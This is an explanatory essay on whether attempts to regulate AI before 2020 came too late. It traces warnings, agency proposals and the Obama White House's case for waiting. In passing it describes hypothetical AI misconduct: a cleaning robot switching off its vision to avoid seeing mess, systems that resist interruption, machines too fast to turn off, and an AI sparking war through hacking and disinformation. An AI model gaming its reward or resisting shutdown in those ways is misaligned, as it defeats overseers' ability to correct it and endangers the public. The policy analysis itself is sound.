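# Did AI regulation come too late? Attempts to govern AI before 2020 and how they are judged

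## What "too late" means, and the main dates

Between 1960 and 2020, scientists, entrepreneurs, legislators and diplomats made many attempts to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Almost none produced binding law written for AI. The best-known law of that kind, the European Union's AI Act, was proposed in April 2021 and passed in 2024. People still disagree about whether this record was a failure. On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, warned a meeting of US state governors that "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it's too late" (David Z. Morris, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk'*, Fortune, 2017).

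Nobody can test the claim that AI regulation came too late without knowing what it was supposedly late for. A speed limit comes too late for people who have already been hit by cars, but it can still protect others. Anyone who makes the claim is comparing the date of regulation with some other date. Writers on the subject use at least three such dates, often without saying which one they mean.

### Late for what?

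A rule is late relative to harm if people have already suffered the thing it forbids. Much safety law is late in this sense. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States began to demand rigorous drug trials after thalidomide had injured more than 10,000 babies. Its AI example is SyRI, a system that the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud. In 2020 a court ruled that SyRI violated human rights because it was opaque and disproportionately affected poor communities. (The paper also says that the ruling brought down the government, which looks like a mistake, since the cabinet resigned in January 2021 over a separate scandal about childcare benefits.) Any AI statute passed after the ruling came too late for the people SyRI had profiled. But such a statute was still on time by another measure, because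 the Dutch state did not depend on SyRI and could stop using it.

The other measure is entrenchment. By this measure, a rule is late if companies have already built their businesses on a technology, and users their habits, so that changing either is slow and expensive. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists market dominance and infrastructure among the things that can make a path hard or impossible to reverse. As entrenchment grows, the case for a strong rule can weaken even while the evidence behind it improves. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares the situation to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before the disease has spread, when the evidence is thin, and may achieve little later, when the evidence is much better.

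The AI Act shows how a rule can be proposed before a technology does harm and still come too late to keep it from becoming entrenched. The European Commission published its proposal nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the proposal addressed systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg pointed out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, well before negotiators tried to fill this gap in late 2023. By then, companies were lobbying to keep the underlying models out of the law.

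Musk was worried instead about loss of control. In that sense, a rule is late if AI that people may be unable to restrain arrives before the rule does. He told the governors that AI threatened civilization in a way that car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs did not. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment for policymakers, calls the probability of losing control "particularly contested". It adds that if the risk is substantial, dealing with it will take a great deal of technical research and institution-building beforehand, and governments that wait until the risk is clear may not have enough time for that work.

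A law can come before both harm and entrenchment and still be too late. Suppose a parliament required developers to prove that their systems would stay under human control, and did so one year before the first system dangerous enough to need such a proof. Nobody would have been hurt and no company would have sold the system yet, but the law would still be too late if working out how to supply the proof took ten years.

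These three claims need different evidence. Court records and audits can show that harm came before a rule. Showing that entrenchment came before a rule requires estimating how companies would have behaved under earlier rules, which nobody observed. A claim about loss of control is the hardest to check, because conclusive evidence would come only from the disaster itself.

### The Collingridge dilemma

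A rule can also come too early. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) gives the example of the first steam trains. The authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which were liable to explode. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes governments today as facing an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

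The idea goes back to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Collingridge argued that society can control a technology early in its life but does not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later the effects are plain, but control has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but no one could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time these effects were clear, too much else depended on the car.

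Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many who cite Collingridge engage little with his arguments. He gave up on predicting the effects of a new technology, but he did not think the problem hopeless, and he looked for ways to choose well without that knowledge. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at small cost. In practice, that means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that take years to build and need specialised infrastructure.

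Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive. Croy objects that deciding how much to pay for it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have known how much to spend on being able to reverse course. Croy answers that total ignorance is rare. The electric car of 1990 was also a new technology, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because so much about cars was already known. This seems right, and it makes the dilemma a question of how much a well-informed official could have known about AI in, say, 2016.

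Regulation has also gone better in the past than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes regulators' knowledge of a risk from their capacity to control it and examines how both have varied from case to case. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, but the article counts civilian nuclear power and aviation among the successes, even though their worst accidents were hard to analyse in advance. The dangers came from a limited number of facilities or from highly standardised machines, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle.

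The article places AI in its most difficult group, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Each of these names covers a changing set of methods and uses. The risks are hard to know because they depend on how people use the methods, and rules are hard to target because a legal definition may cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects much of the thinking about it. In that book, Marchant argues that the gap is widening because computing power and DNA sequencing have improved exponentially while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react. He gives the example of the US Congress, which tied clean-air deadlines to a particular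 ozone standard and made no allowance for the standard changing, although the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. In a 2018 post for the Technology Liberation Front, Adam Thierer, an advocate of waiting to regulate, adds that the problem also has a social cause, because people adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones.

Broad wording is only a partial solution. The drafters of the US Copyright Act of 1976 tried to make it neutral between technologies, but home video recorders and streaming still led to disputes they had not foreseen, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). The paper describes lawmakers as caught between "reckless action" without enough facts and "paralysis". It concludes that courts applying broad statutes and common-law doctrines typically respond to change faster than legislatures do. Marchant's suggestions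 include laws that expire unless renewed and compulsory reviews at fixed intervals. Both would also make mistaken rules easier to correct, as Collingridge wanted.

Collingridge's dilemma concerns ignorance and entrenchment, while the pacing problem concerns speed. In 2016, a parliament might have needed years to regulate AI even if it knew exactly what to do, and it might have passed the wrong law even if it could legislate in a week.

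### Hard law, soft law and kinds of AI

Whether regulation was late also depends on what counts as regulation. Hard law means rules that a court or regulator can enforce, such as statutes, regulations and treaties. Soft law means guidance, principles, codes and voluntary commitments that no one can enforce directly. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) calls soft law a second-best solution and often "the only game in town". Organisations can adopt and revise it quickly, and it can apply across borders. But its wording tends to be vague, the companies most in need of restraint can ignore it, and some use it to look as if they are dealing with a problem when they are not.

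The two are less distinct than the definitions suggest. An insurer can make following a voluntary code a condition of cover, and a research funder can make it a condition of a grant. Consumer-protection agencies can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

In January 2019, Marchant thought it "safe to say" that comprehensive regulation of AI was some time away, unless a disaster provoked it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act a little over two years later, without such a disaster. His forecast has held up better internationally. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, still describes the international response as "overwhelmingly non-binding".

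"AI" also covers several things. Narrow AI does one kind of task. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Robotics Law Journal, 2016) summarises the White House's 2016 report, whose examples include strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI, or AGI, means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can be used for many tasks but need not match people at all of them.

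Most proposals before 2020 concerned narrow AI and robots, including armed robots. A few, such as Musk's, concerned general AI or superintelligence. Hardly any covered general-purpose models, which had barely reached the market. A critic who says officials should have regulated "AI" in 2017 may therefore mean a law on hiring software or one on machines that did not exist at the time.

### The main dates

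In *AI Policies Redux*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer who has compiled two sourcebooks of AI policy, urges newcomers to recognise how long governments have been trying to regulate AI. He traces the topic back to a debate over autonomous weapons more than forty years ago. The table starts even earlier and includes data protection law, which *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes as a possible legal answer to large bureaucracies and the automated processing of personal data. The entries for 2007, January 2017 and April 2018 follow Marchant, and the entry for 2013 follows Chesterman.

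| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns in *Science* that machines may act too fast for people to correct them | Warning |
| 1970 | The German state of Hesse passes the first data protection law | Hard law |
| 1995 | An EU directive lets people refuse, with exceptions, important decisions made solely by computer | Hard law |
| 2007 | South Korea's government starts a robot ethics charter; no final version appears online | Soft law |
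| 2013 | A UN special rapporteur calls for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons | Call for rules |
| 2014 | States begin talks on autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention | Negotiation |
| 2015 | Sam Altman, later head of OpenAI, calls for regulation of "superhuman machine intelligence" | Call for rules |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | Official report |
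| January 2017 | Researchers meeting at Asilomar, California, agree on 23 AI principles | Soft law |
| February 2017 | The European Parliament asks the Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics | Call for rules |
| July 2017 | Musk urges US governors to regulate AI before it is "too late" | Warning |
| April 2018 | The Commission issues an AI strategy with no new rules; a House of Lords report opposes blanket AI-specific regulation | Official reports |
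| May 2018 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation takes effect, with limits on fully automated decisions | Hard law |
| April 2019 | Members of the US Congress introduce the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which never reaches a vote | Bill |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | Proposed hard law |

Only three of the fifteen entries are binding laws passed by legislators, and all three are data protection laws that were not written specifically for AI. The 2018 regulation replaced the 1995 directive. People read this record in four ways. Some hold that officials ignored clear warnings from scientists and entrepreneurs. Others hold that waiting was right, because early rules would have addressed the wrong problems and held back useful work. The Regulatory Review found that some people in Silicon Valley still thought it far too early to regulate in February 2026. Critics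 of the industry hold that companies diverted demands for law into voluntary ethics commitments, which required little of them. Many lawyers hold that the gap in regulation was smaller than it looks, because laws on data protection, discrimination and product safety already applied.

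## The case that officials ignored clear warnings

Musk is the best-known holder of the first view. In *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*, Mollman (2023) quotes him saying that he saw the technology coming "from well before GPT-1", OpenAI's first large language model, and tried for years to warn the public. A serious argument supports his complaint. Scientists had described the danger in print since 1960, and by 2017 entrepreneurs and legal scholars had proposed specific ways to deal with it. Few companies would have had to comply with regulation at that time, and OpenAI did not exist when Altman first called for it.

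Several of the proposals would have helped officials learn about the technology. Altman wanted companies to show regulators what their systems could do, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, wanted a federal commission of robotics experts. These proposals weaken the usual reply that officials did not know enough to write good rules. A government can hire people to watch a technology without knowing where it will lead, so if officials were still ignorant in 2020, that was partly because they had not adopted such measures. This is the best version of the case because it makes waiting partly responsible for the ignorance described in Collingridge's dilemma.

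### From Wiener to Asilomar

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that people can always step in and correct a machine because they built it. He argued that because machines work faster than people, we may understand everything a machine does only long after it has finished, when criticism is no use. He compared this to a driver who reacts too late to stop the car before it hits a wall.

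Wiener based his evidence partly on a checkers program that learned from its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could clearly beat its programmer, who no longer had full control over its tactics. Wiener also worried that machines would pursue badly chosen goals. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles might win by the games' scoring rules and destroy the country it was defending. With a fast enough machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

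Wiener described both problems very well, and researchers still worry about them. But he asked no government to do anything, so officials in 1960 had no proposal to adopt or reject. He also declined to make a prediction of his own when friends told him that a machine would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years.

In April 2000, Wired published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons were not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials or large facilities. He expected computers to be powerful enough by about 2030 to support robots as intelligent as people. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge, modelled on the treaties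 against biological and chemical weapons. He accepted that inspectors would have to intrude on companies' secrets on an unprecedented scale.

Joy's proposal would have been binding, and he made it fifteen years before Altman made his. But it was so sweeping that officials' failure to adopt it is weak evidence of poor judgment. Relinquishment required someone to distinguish computer research that would lead to dangerous robots from research that would lead to better search engines, and nobody in 2000 could do that.

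The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organised the warnings that drew the most experts. Thousands of people, including Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed its open letter of January 2015. They wrote that AI could bring great benefits and asked for more research on making it reliable and beneficial. In an accompanying document, the organisers listed legal questions, such as liability for driverless cars, as topics for study. That month, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

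Two years later the institute brought researchers together at Asilomar and published 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. One calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that can improve or copy themselves, but none specifies who would impose the measures or sets a penalty for ignoring them. Others call for research funding and for a healthy exchange between researchers and policymakers. An official who read the first letter and the principles in early 2017 would have learned that many experts were worried and wanted research funding. The institute did ask for a ban on autonomous weapons, in a separate letter of July 2015.

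### Altman's 2015 proposal

Altman was much more specific. In 2015 he ran Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called on the United States and every other government to regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence". The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

He wanted a new agency to do the work, because he thought the US government had "broken all trust with the tech community". (He asked the Senate for an agency again in 2023.) Its first job would be to monitor progress. It would look worldwide for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or seemed to be getting help from one. It would also observe the companies working on the problem, which would periodically show regulators their current capabilities without having to disclose their methods.

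Altman suggested that the agency could require safeguards against accidents once development passed "a certain checkpoint". Developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, have a human intervene at each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. He was not optimistic that these measures would stop anything except accidental errors, because he thought people would always be the weak link.

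Altman also wanted operating rules for the first superhuman system. It must not harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It should detect rival systems but do nothing about them, and otherwise it should have no effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of this, so he asked for generous research funding for groups that complied with the rules, especially those working on safety. Finally, he called for a longer-term plan for living alongside such machines, which he thought could wait.

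Altman expected the rules to work partly through funding, because most venture capital firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws, so a developer who flouted the rules would struggle to raise money. Some people feared that regulation would give another country the lead, but Altman answered that a little regulation was unlikely to cancel US companies' huge head start.

A government could not have adopted the operating rules in 2015, as Altman said himself. The safeguards depended on a checkpoint that he did not define, so no company could have told when its obligations began. The capability demonstrations were much more practical, and if officials missed a low-cost opportunity, this was probably it. Regulators could have held them without any theory of how to control a superhuman machine. They would have cost the companies little, and a government that found them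 useless could have dropped them, which is the kind of decision Collingridge recommended.

Altman made his warning easier to ignore by writing that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". He thought the technical work behind the safeguards would be enormous and had to start at once. But President Barack Obama concluded from the same forecast that governments could relax.

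### What Musk told Obama and the governors

Musk wrote in 2023 that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with then-President Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. He told the story again in court in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. "I really just wanted to warn him about AI," he testified, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed the meeting was about AI safety. Savitt implied throughout that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge.

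Obama has since confirmed the warning. In December 2026 he recalled Musk telling him at the White House in 2015 that artificial general intelligence could destroy humanity, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Going to Destroy Humanity'* (2026). He also remembered similar concerns from Altman. Hindustan Times' *Barack Obama recalls Elon Musk’s early fears about AI* (2026) adds that he thought Musk was genuinely alarmed. Obama had already told Wired in 2016 that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who were concerned about superintelligent machines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to control such machines, quoted the interview at the time in its *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

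The evidence that Musk asked for a regulator is weaker. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warned Barack Obama 11 Years Ago* (2026) bases the claim on both Obama's recollection and a post by Musk. But in Haberler's *Obama, Musk'ın 2015'te yapay zeka riski uyarısı yaptığını açıkladı* (2026), a Turkish report from the Anadolu news agency, Obama describes the warning, and only Musk says that the purpose was to create a safety agency. The occasion is also uncertain, because Mollman mentions a dinner in San Francisco in February 2015 that may have been a separate meeting. It seems safe to say that Musk warned Obama in 2015. He likely also asked for an agency, though the only evidence for this is his own word.

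Obama was not persuaded that the matter was urgent. Musk testified that Obama did not think the AI of the time was good enough to be frightening, according to Telecomlive's *Elon Musk's testimony against Sam Altman in OpenAI trial*. This is consistent with what Obama told Wired in 2016. He said it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, but he spoke of "three decades, five decades", if it came at all, and expected that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. He and Altman therefore gave roughly similar dates but differed on whether preparations had to begin immediately. Neither estimated how long those preparations would take.

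Obama now wants much more oversight of AI. *The one thing Obama says 2028 Democrats can't ignore* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he has called for federal inspectors at AI labs and a "gateway" where they would verify that products are safe before release. This goes further than Altman's capability demonstrations. Obama also conceded that "the genie's a little bit out of the bottle". People who think officials missed their chance can fairly cite him, but he was speaking after eleven years of progress that he had not expected in 2015.

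By July 2017 Musk was making his request in public. He told the governors that companies needed a regulator to make them all pause and check that their systems were safe. As Morris reported, if one company paused alone, its shareholders would ask why its competitors were moving faster. Musk also described how an AI might use hacking and disinformation to start a war and raise the value of defence investments.

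Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised that Elon Musk wanted regulations "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Ducey and John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, pressed Musk for specifics. Musk replied that government should first better understand how fast AI was advancing, CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports.

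Musk had said that waiting would be fatal, yet when governors asked what to do, he recommended study, which was a considerable concession. The two positions are compatible if the study is done by an agency with access to the companies, roughly what Altman had proposed. But state governors could do little with the advice.

Hickenlooper took the warning seriously anyway. He told NPR that once people have an interest in something, regulating it means "taking away something from somebody who's already got it". He suggested that governors of both parties work together on possible solutions. Musk also met several governors privately at the conference. The recorded topic of his meetings with the governors of Louisiana, Rhode Island and Connecticut was whether Tesla could sell cars directly to customers.

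### Three designs for a regulator

Legal scholars were more specific than Musk. Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2014, points out that federal agencies were dealing with robots separately. The Federal Aviation Administration handled drones, the highway-safety agency handled driverless cars, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled surgical robots. When drivers complained that their Toyotas were accelerating on their own, the Department of Transportation had to ask NASA engineers to help examine the electronics. Calo wanted a single body of experts that would advise agencies, courts and lawmakers but would not make rules, at least at first.

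In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency with much stronger powers. It would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, and could keep dangerous ones off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective, as the FDA does with drugs. It could also require disclosure and restrict how people used an algorithm after approval. Tutt thought lawsuits and criminal law would work badly on their own, because they mostly apply after someone has been hurt and because even an algorithm's makers may be unable to predict or explain what it does.

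Matthew Scherer, also a lawyer, proposed giving companies a financial reason to submit AI systems for review without banning the sale of unreviewed ones. His *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) outlines an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. A company that sold an uncertified system would face strict liability, meaning it would owe compensation for any harm the system caused, however careful it had been. A victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. If the agency had certified the system, the victim would generally have to prove negligence.

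Scherer's design spares officials from deciding in advance which systems to ban, but it works only for harm that a company can pay for. The threat of damages does little to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would cost far more than it could pay or leave nobody to sue, and Musk and Altman feared that kind of harm. Tutt's agency could in principle have blocked a dangerous system before its release, but it would have needed a safety test, and nobody had one for superhuman machines.

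Regulators could have started with existing tests for narrow systems, such as software that scores loan applicants or steers a car. These tests included measuring error rates and comparing results between groups of people. The complaint that officials neglected workable designs is strongest for these systems. But it concerns ordinary harm, and gives little support to the claim that a law in 2017 would have kept superintelligence under control.

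### Law or research money?

Joy, Altman, Musk, Calo, Tutt and Scherer all wanted governments to create new rules or institutions, although Calo's commission would have begun by giving advice and Musk left the details open. None of the six worked as an AI researcher, and the researchers who worried about advanced AI mostly asked for research.

The White House report of October 2016 recommended investing in long-term research but concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". MIRI had studied those concerns for longer than almost anyone and had good reason to object if officials were dismissing them, but it called the result "very promising" and found the recommendations on general AI reasonable.

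MIRI had not asked for regulation. In its 2016 submission to the White House, its director, Nate Soares, wrote that "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space". He cited experts' uncertainty about the future and the good that AI could do in the near term, and he asked the government to encourage research on safety and control. Soares later changed his mind, and in 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a book calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

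MIRI also published extracts about safety and the long-term future from fourteen of the submissions, cautioning that it had cut some important context. No one quoted in them asks for a new agency or statute. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested public funding for research on AI that shares its users' values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, listed four research topics, including how to interrupt a system that has an incentive to resist. The Future of Life Institute asked for more money for safety research. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarm altogether. He could quote the Future of Life Institute, which had said that the best way to manage AI was to speed up safety research and not to impede the technology.

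Officials also heard from specialists who thought the warnings were wrong. Stephen Smith wrote on behalf of AAAI, a leading scientific society for AI, that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. He blamed the alarm partly on "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines". Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained about "celebrity non-experts". After Musk's 2017 speech, Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, told NPR that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence. An official who dismissed Musk's fears in those years could reasonably believe most of the field agreed.

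Smith came closer than anyone else in the extracts to asking for a legal limit. He cited financial markets, where traders had competed to decide as quickly as possible, and asked the government to consider whether some settings needed limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could still oversee them. Wiener had described the same danger in 1960.

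## The case that waiting was right

The officials who heard these warnings explained in writing why they did not act on them. They thought existing agencies could handle AI in cars, aircraft and other products, and they expected a premature law to do the public more harm than good. They also had a precedent in the internet, which the US government had deliberately left mostly unregulated in the 1990s.

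Few defenders of waiting argued for doing nothing. The better version of their position is that a government should study a technology first and write rules once it knows what they should prevent. This answers the complaint that officials stayed ignorant because they waited, but only if they studied the technology in the meantime.

### The internet as a precedent

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, its policy for online trade. Eighteen federal agencies produced it under Ira Magaziner, a senior presidential adviser, according to *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter. Magaziner described the framework as a government commitment not to act. The internet was to be "a market driven arena not a regulated industry", according to the White House summary. In a directive (White House,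 1997), President Bill Clinton told agency heads to follow the framework's principles.

Clinton's officials argued that attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if the rules were specific to one technology. They saw the slowness of law as a reason not to legislate, while Marchant treats it as a problem to fix.

The drafters also wanted to act quickly. Some governments were considering licences, taxes and limits on content, and the drafters hoped to stop such measures "before they take root". They asked for a quick agreement to keep the internet free of tariffs, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". They feared that rules would become entrenched, as Collingridge feared that technologies would. The same concern weakens the reply that Congress could simply have repealed a mistaken AI law, because the new agency and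 the companies it had already certified would have had reasons to keep the law.

In *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years*, Thierer bases his case for waiting on the history of American communications policy. In the late 1960s, the Federal Communications Commission began to separate "basic" communications services, which it regulated as monopolies, from "enhanced" computer services, which it mostly left alone. The distinction influenced the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which left the internet largely unregulated. Search engines, social media and smartphones were therefore "born free", in Thierer's phrase. AI depends on the same computers and networks, so it inherited the same treatment.

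The companies flourished, but it is harder to say how much they owed to light regulation, because American companies also had public research money and a huge home market. The government also intervened at times. AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* (2021), an annotated chapter of a 2016 report by a Stanford study panel, credits early legal decisions on liability and speech with helping to make the internet commercially viable. The best known of these, a 1996 statute, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

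The framework called for industry to protect privacy voluntarily, but promised that if this failed, "we will reevaluate this policy". It gave a sharper warning about data collected from children, and Congress passed a law on that the following year. By 2020, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law for businesses. The framework had set no date and no measure of failure, so nobody could say when the waiting was supposed to end.

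### The White House report of 2016

Obama took a similar approach to AI. On 12 October 2016 Wired published his conversation with Joi Ito, the director of MIT's Media Lab, as MIT News reported. Early in a technology's development, Obama said, "a thousand flowers should bloom". He wanted government to invest heavily in research and regulate fairly lightly. Thierer notes that Obama also expected government to become "involved a little bit more" as technologies matured. Ducey's objection to Musk the following summer, that nobody yet knew what they were dealing with, was also an argument for waiting until the technology took shape.

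The White House report has the same date as the interview. A subcommittee of officials from more than twenty agencies and offices prepared it in about five months. More than 2,000 people attended their public workshops in Washington, Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, and the officials received 161 responses to a request for comments. They found a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time". Respondents thought the goals and structure of existing regulation were sufficient and wanted agencies to adapt it where necessary.

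This consensus deserves some weight, since it included safety researchers such as Soares. But people who answer a government request for comments are not a random sample, and some disliked regulation in general. American Action Forum's *What’s Missing From the White House’s Reports on AI?* (2016) welcomed the conclusion, which matched the free-market think tank's own submission. It mainly complained that officials had paid too little attention to entrepreneurs.

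The officials set out a method for agencies to follow when AI appeared in a product. An agency should first ask which risks AI would reduce and which it would increase. It should then check whether existing rules already dealt with those risks, and adapt them if they did not. If the adapted rules threatened to raise costs or delay useful products, the agency should look for a cheaper version that kept people just as safe. This required expertise, so the officials recommended bringing technical specialists into regulatory decisions at a senior level. Calo had proposed a commission to address the same shortage of expertise, but the officials wanted to address it inside each agency.

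The method works best where an agency already regulates the technology, as with driverless cars. But no federal regulator was responsible for checking the software that some judges used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The officials cited ProPublica's evidence that one commercial tool produced racially biased scores. They recommended that federal agencies take "extra care" with their own systems and review the terms of grants that paid for such tools in the states. The case for leaving the matter to the market is much weaker here, because the 1997 framework dealt with buyers and sellers who chose to do business with each other, and a defendant has no such choice about a risk score.

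### Would the right policies have been the same?

The officials also wrote that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not Musk and others were right to fear superintelligence. They argued that the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and to fund research on longer-term ones.

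The argument holds for much of what they recommended. Researchers at the Pittsburgh workshop discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues about the ways a cleaning robot could go wrong. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision. Research that prevented this would be useful for household robots and possibly for much more capable systems. Hiring technical staff would also have been worthwhile on either view.

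The argument for waiting fails for monitoring. The officials asked their subcommittee to watch for milestones that might show that general AI was approaching and to report regularly to senior leaders. One milestone researchers had suggested was a robot that could do the full range of routine housework as well as a person. Another was a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn other tasks much more quickly, such as writing poetry in Russian. Companies were to keep the government informed of their progress, but only voluntarily.

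The officials saw the problem with this. Commercial labs regularly published their findings in 2016, but the officials wrote that monitoring might become more difficult if competition made the labs more secretive. A government that believed the fears would have wanted a reporting duty that still worked when companies preferred to say nothing, roughly what Altman had proposed. Although a government that thought the fears baseless could have managed without this duty, the duty would have imposed little burden, so even a modest chance that the fears were justified was probably enough to make it worthwhile.

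A government worried about superintelligence would also have funded research differently. The officials wanted more basic research on AI in general, and Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. But if superintelligence was a real danger, faster progress across the field would leave less time to make it safe. A worried government would have put safety research first and thought harder about paying to speed up the rest. It would also have planned what to do when AI reached a milestone, whereas the 2016 recommendations had officials update the list of milestones and pass on the news.

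All of this mattered less if there was plenty of time. In their cover letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. But the report also cites a survey in which half the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, then only 24 years away. The officials called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, which was as good a reason to prepare for an earlier date as it was to avoid basing policy on 2040.

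### Can a statute define AI?

The Stanford panel raised a more practical difficulty. It was part of AI100, a project that plans to study AI's effects periodically for a century. In September 2016 its 17 members concluded that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI "isn't any one thing" and its risks vary greatly between fields. They expected different industries to need different rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, endorsed this view and warned against using "too broad a brush". Calo was on the panel, and its view was compatible with his proposal for an advisory commission.

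The White House officials had also found that the boundary of what counts as AI moves. People may say that a problem requires AI until someone solves it, and then call the solution routine data processing. A statute that relied on the ordinary meaning of "AI" could therefore stop covering a technology just as the technology became common.

Later attempts to define AI support the panel. Trump's executive order of 2019 defined AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which is circular. Congress had done better in August 2018, when it put five alternative definitions into a defence act, but one of them covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which arguably includes a spelling checker. Such breadth does much more damage in a law with penalties than in a research programme. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still finds that few of the governments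 trying to regulate AI can define it, and discusses a definition problem in the EU's AI Act.

A legislature can often avoid the difficulty by regulating what a system does. The EU's 1995 limits on automated decisions applied whether or not the computer used AI, and a US law on automated decisions about loans or jobs could have done the same. The panel's objection is therefore weak against laws on particular uses, but strong against a general AI agency like Tutt's or Scherer's, which would have needed to know which software it was responsible for. Regulating industry by industry also doesn't help much with superhuman machines, which would not belong to any one industry.

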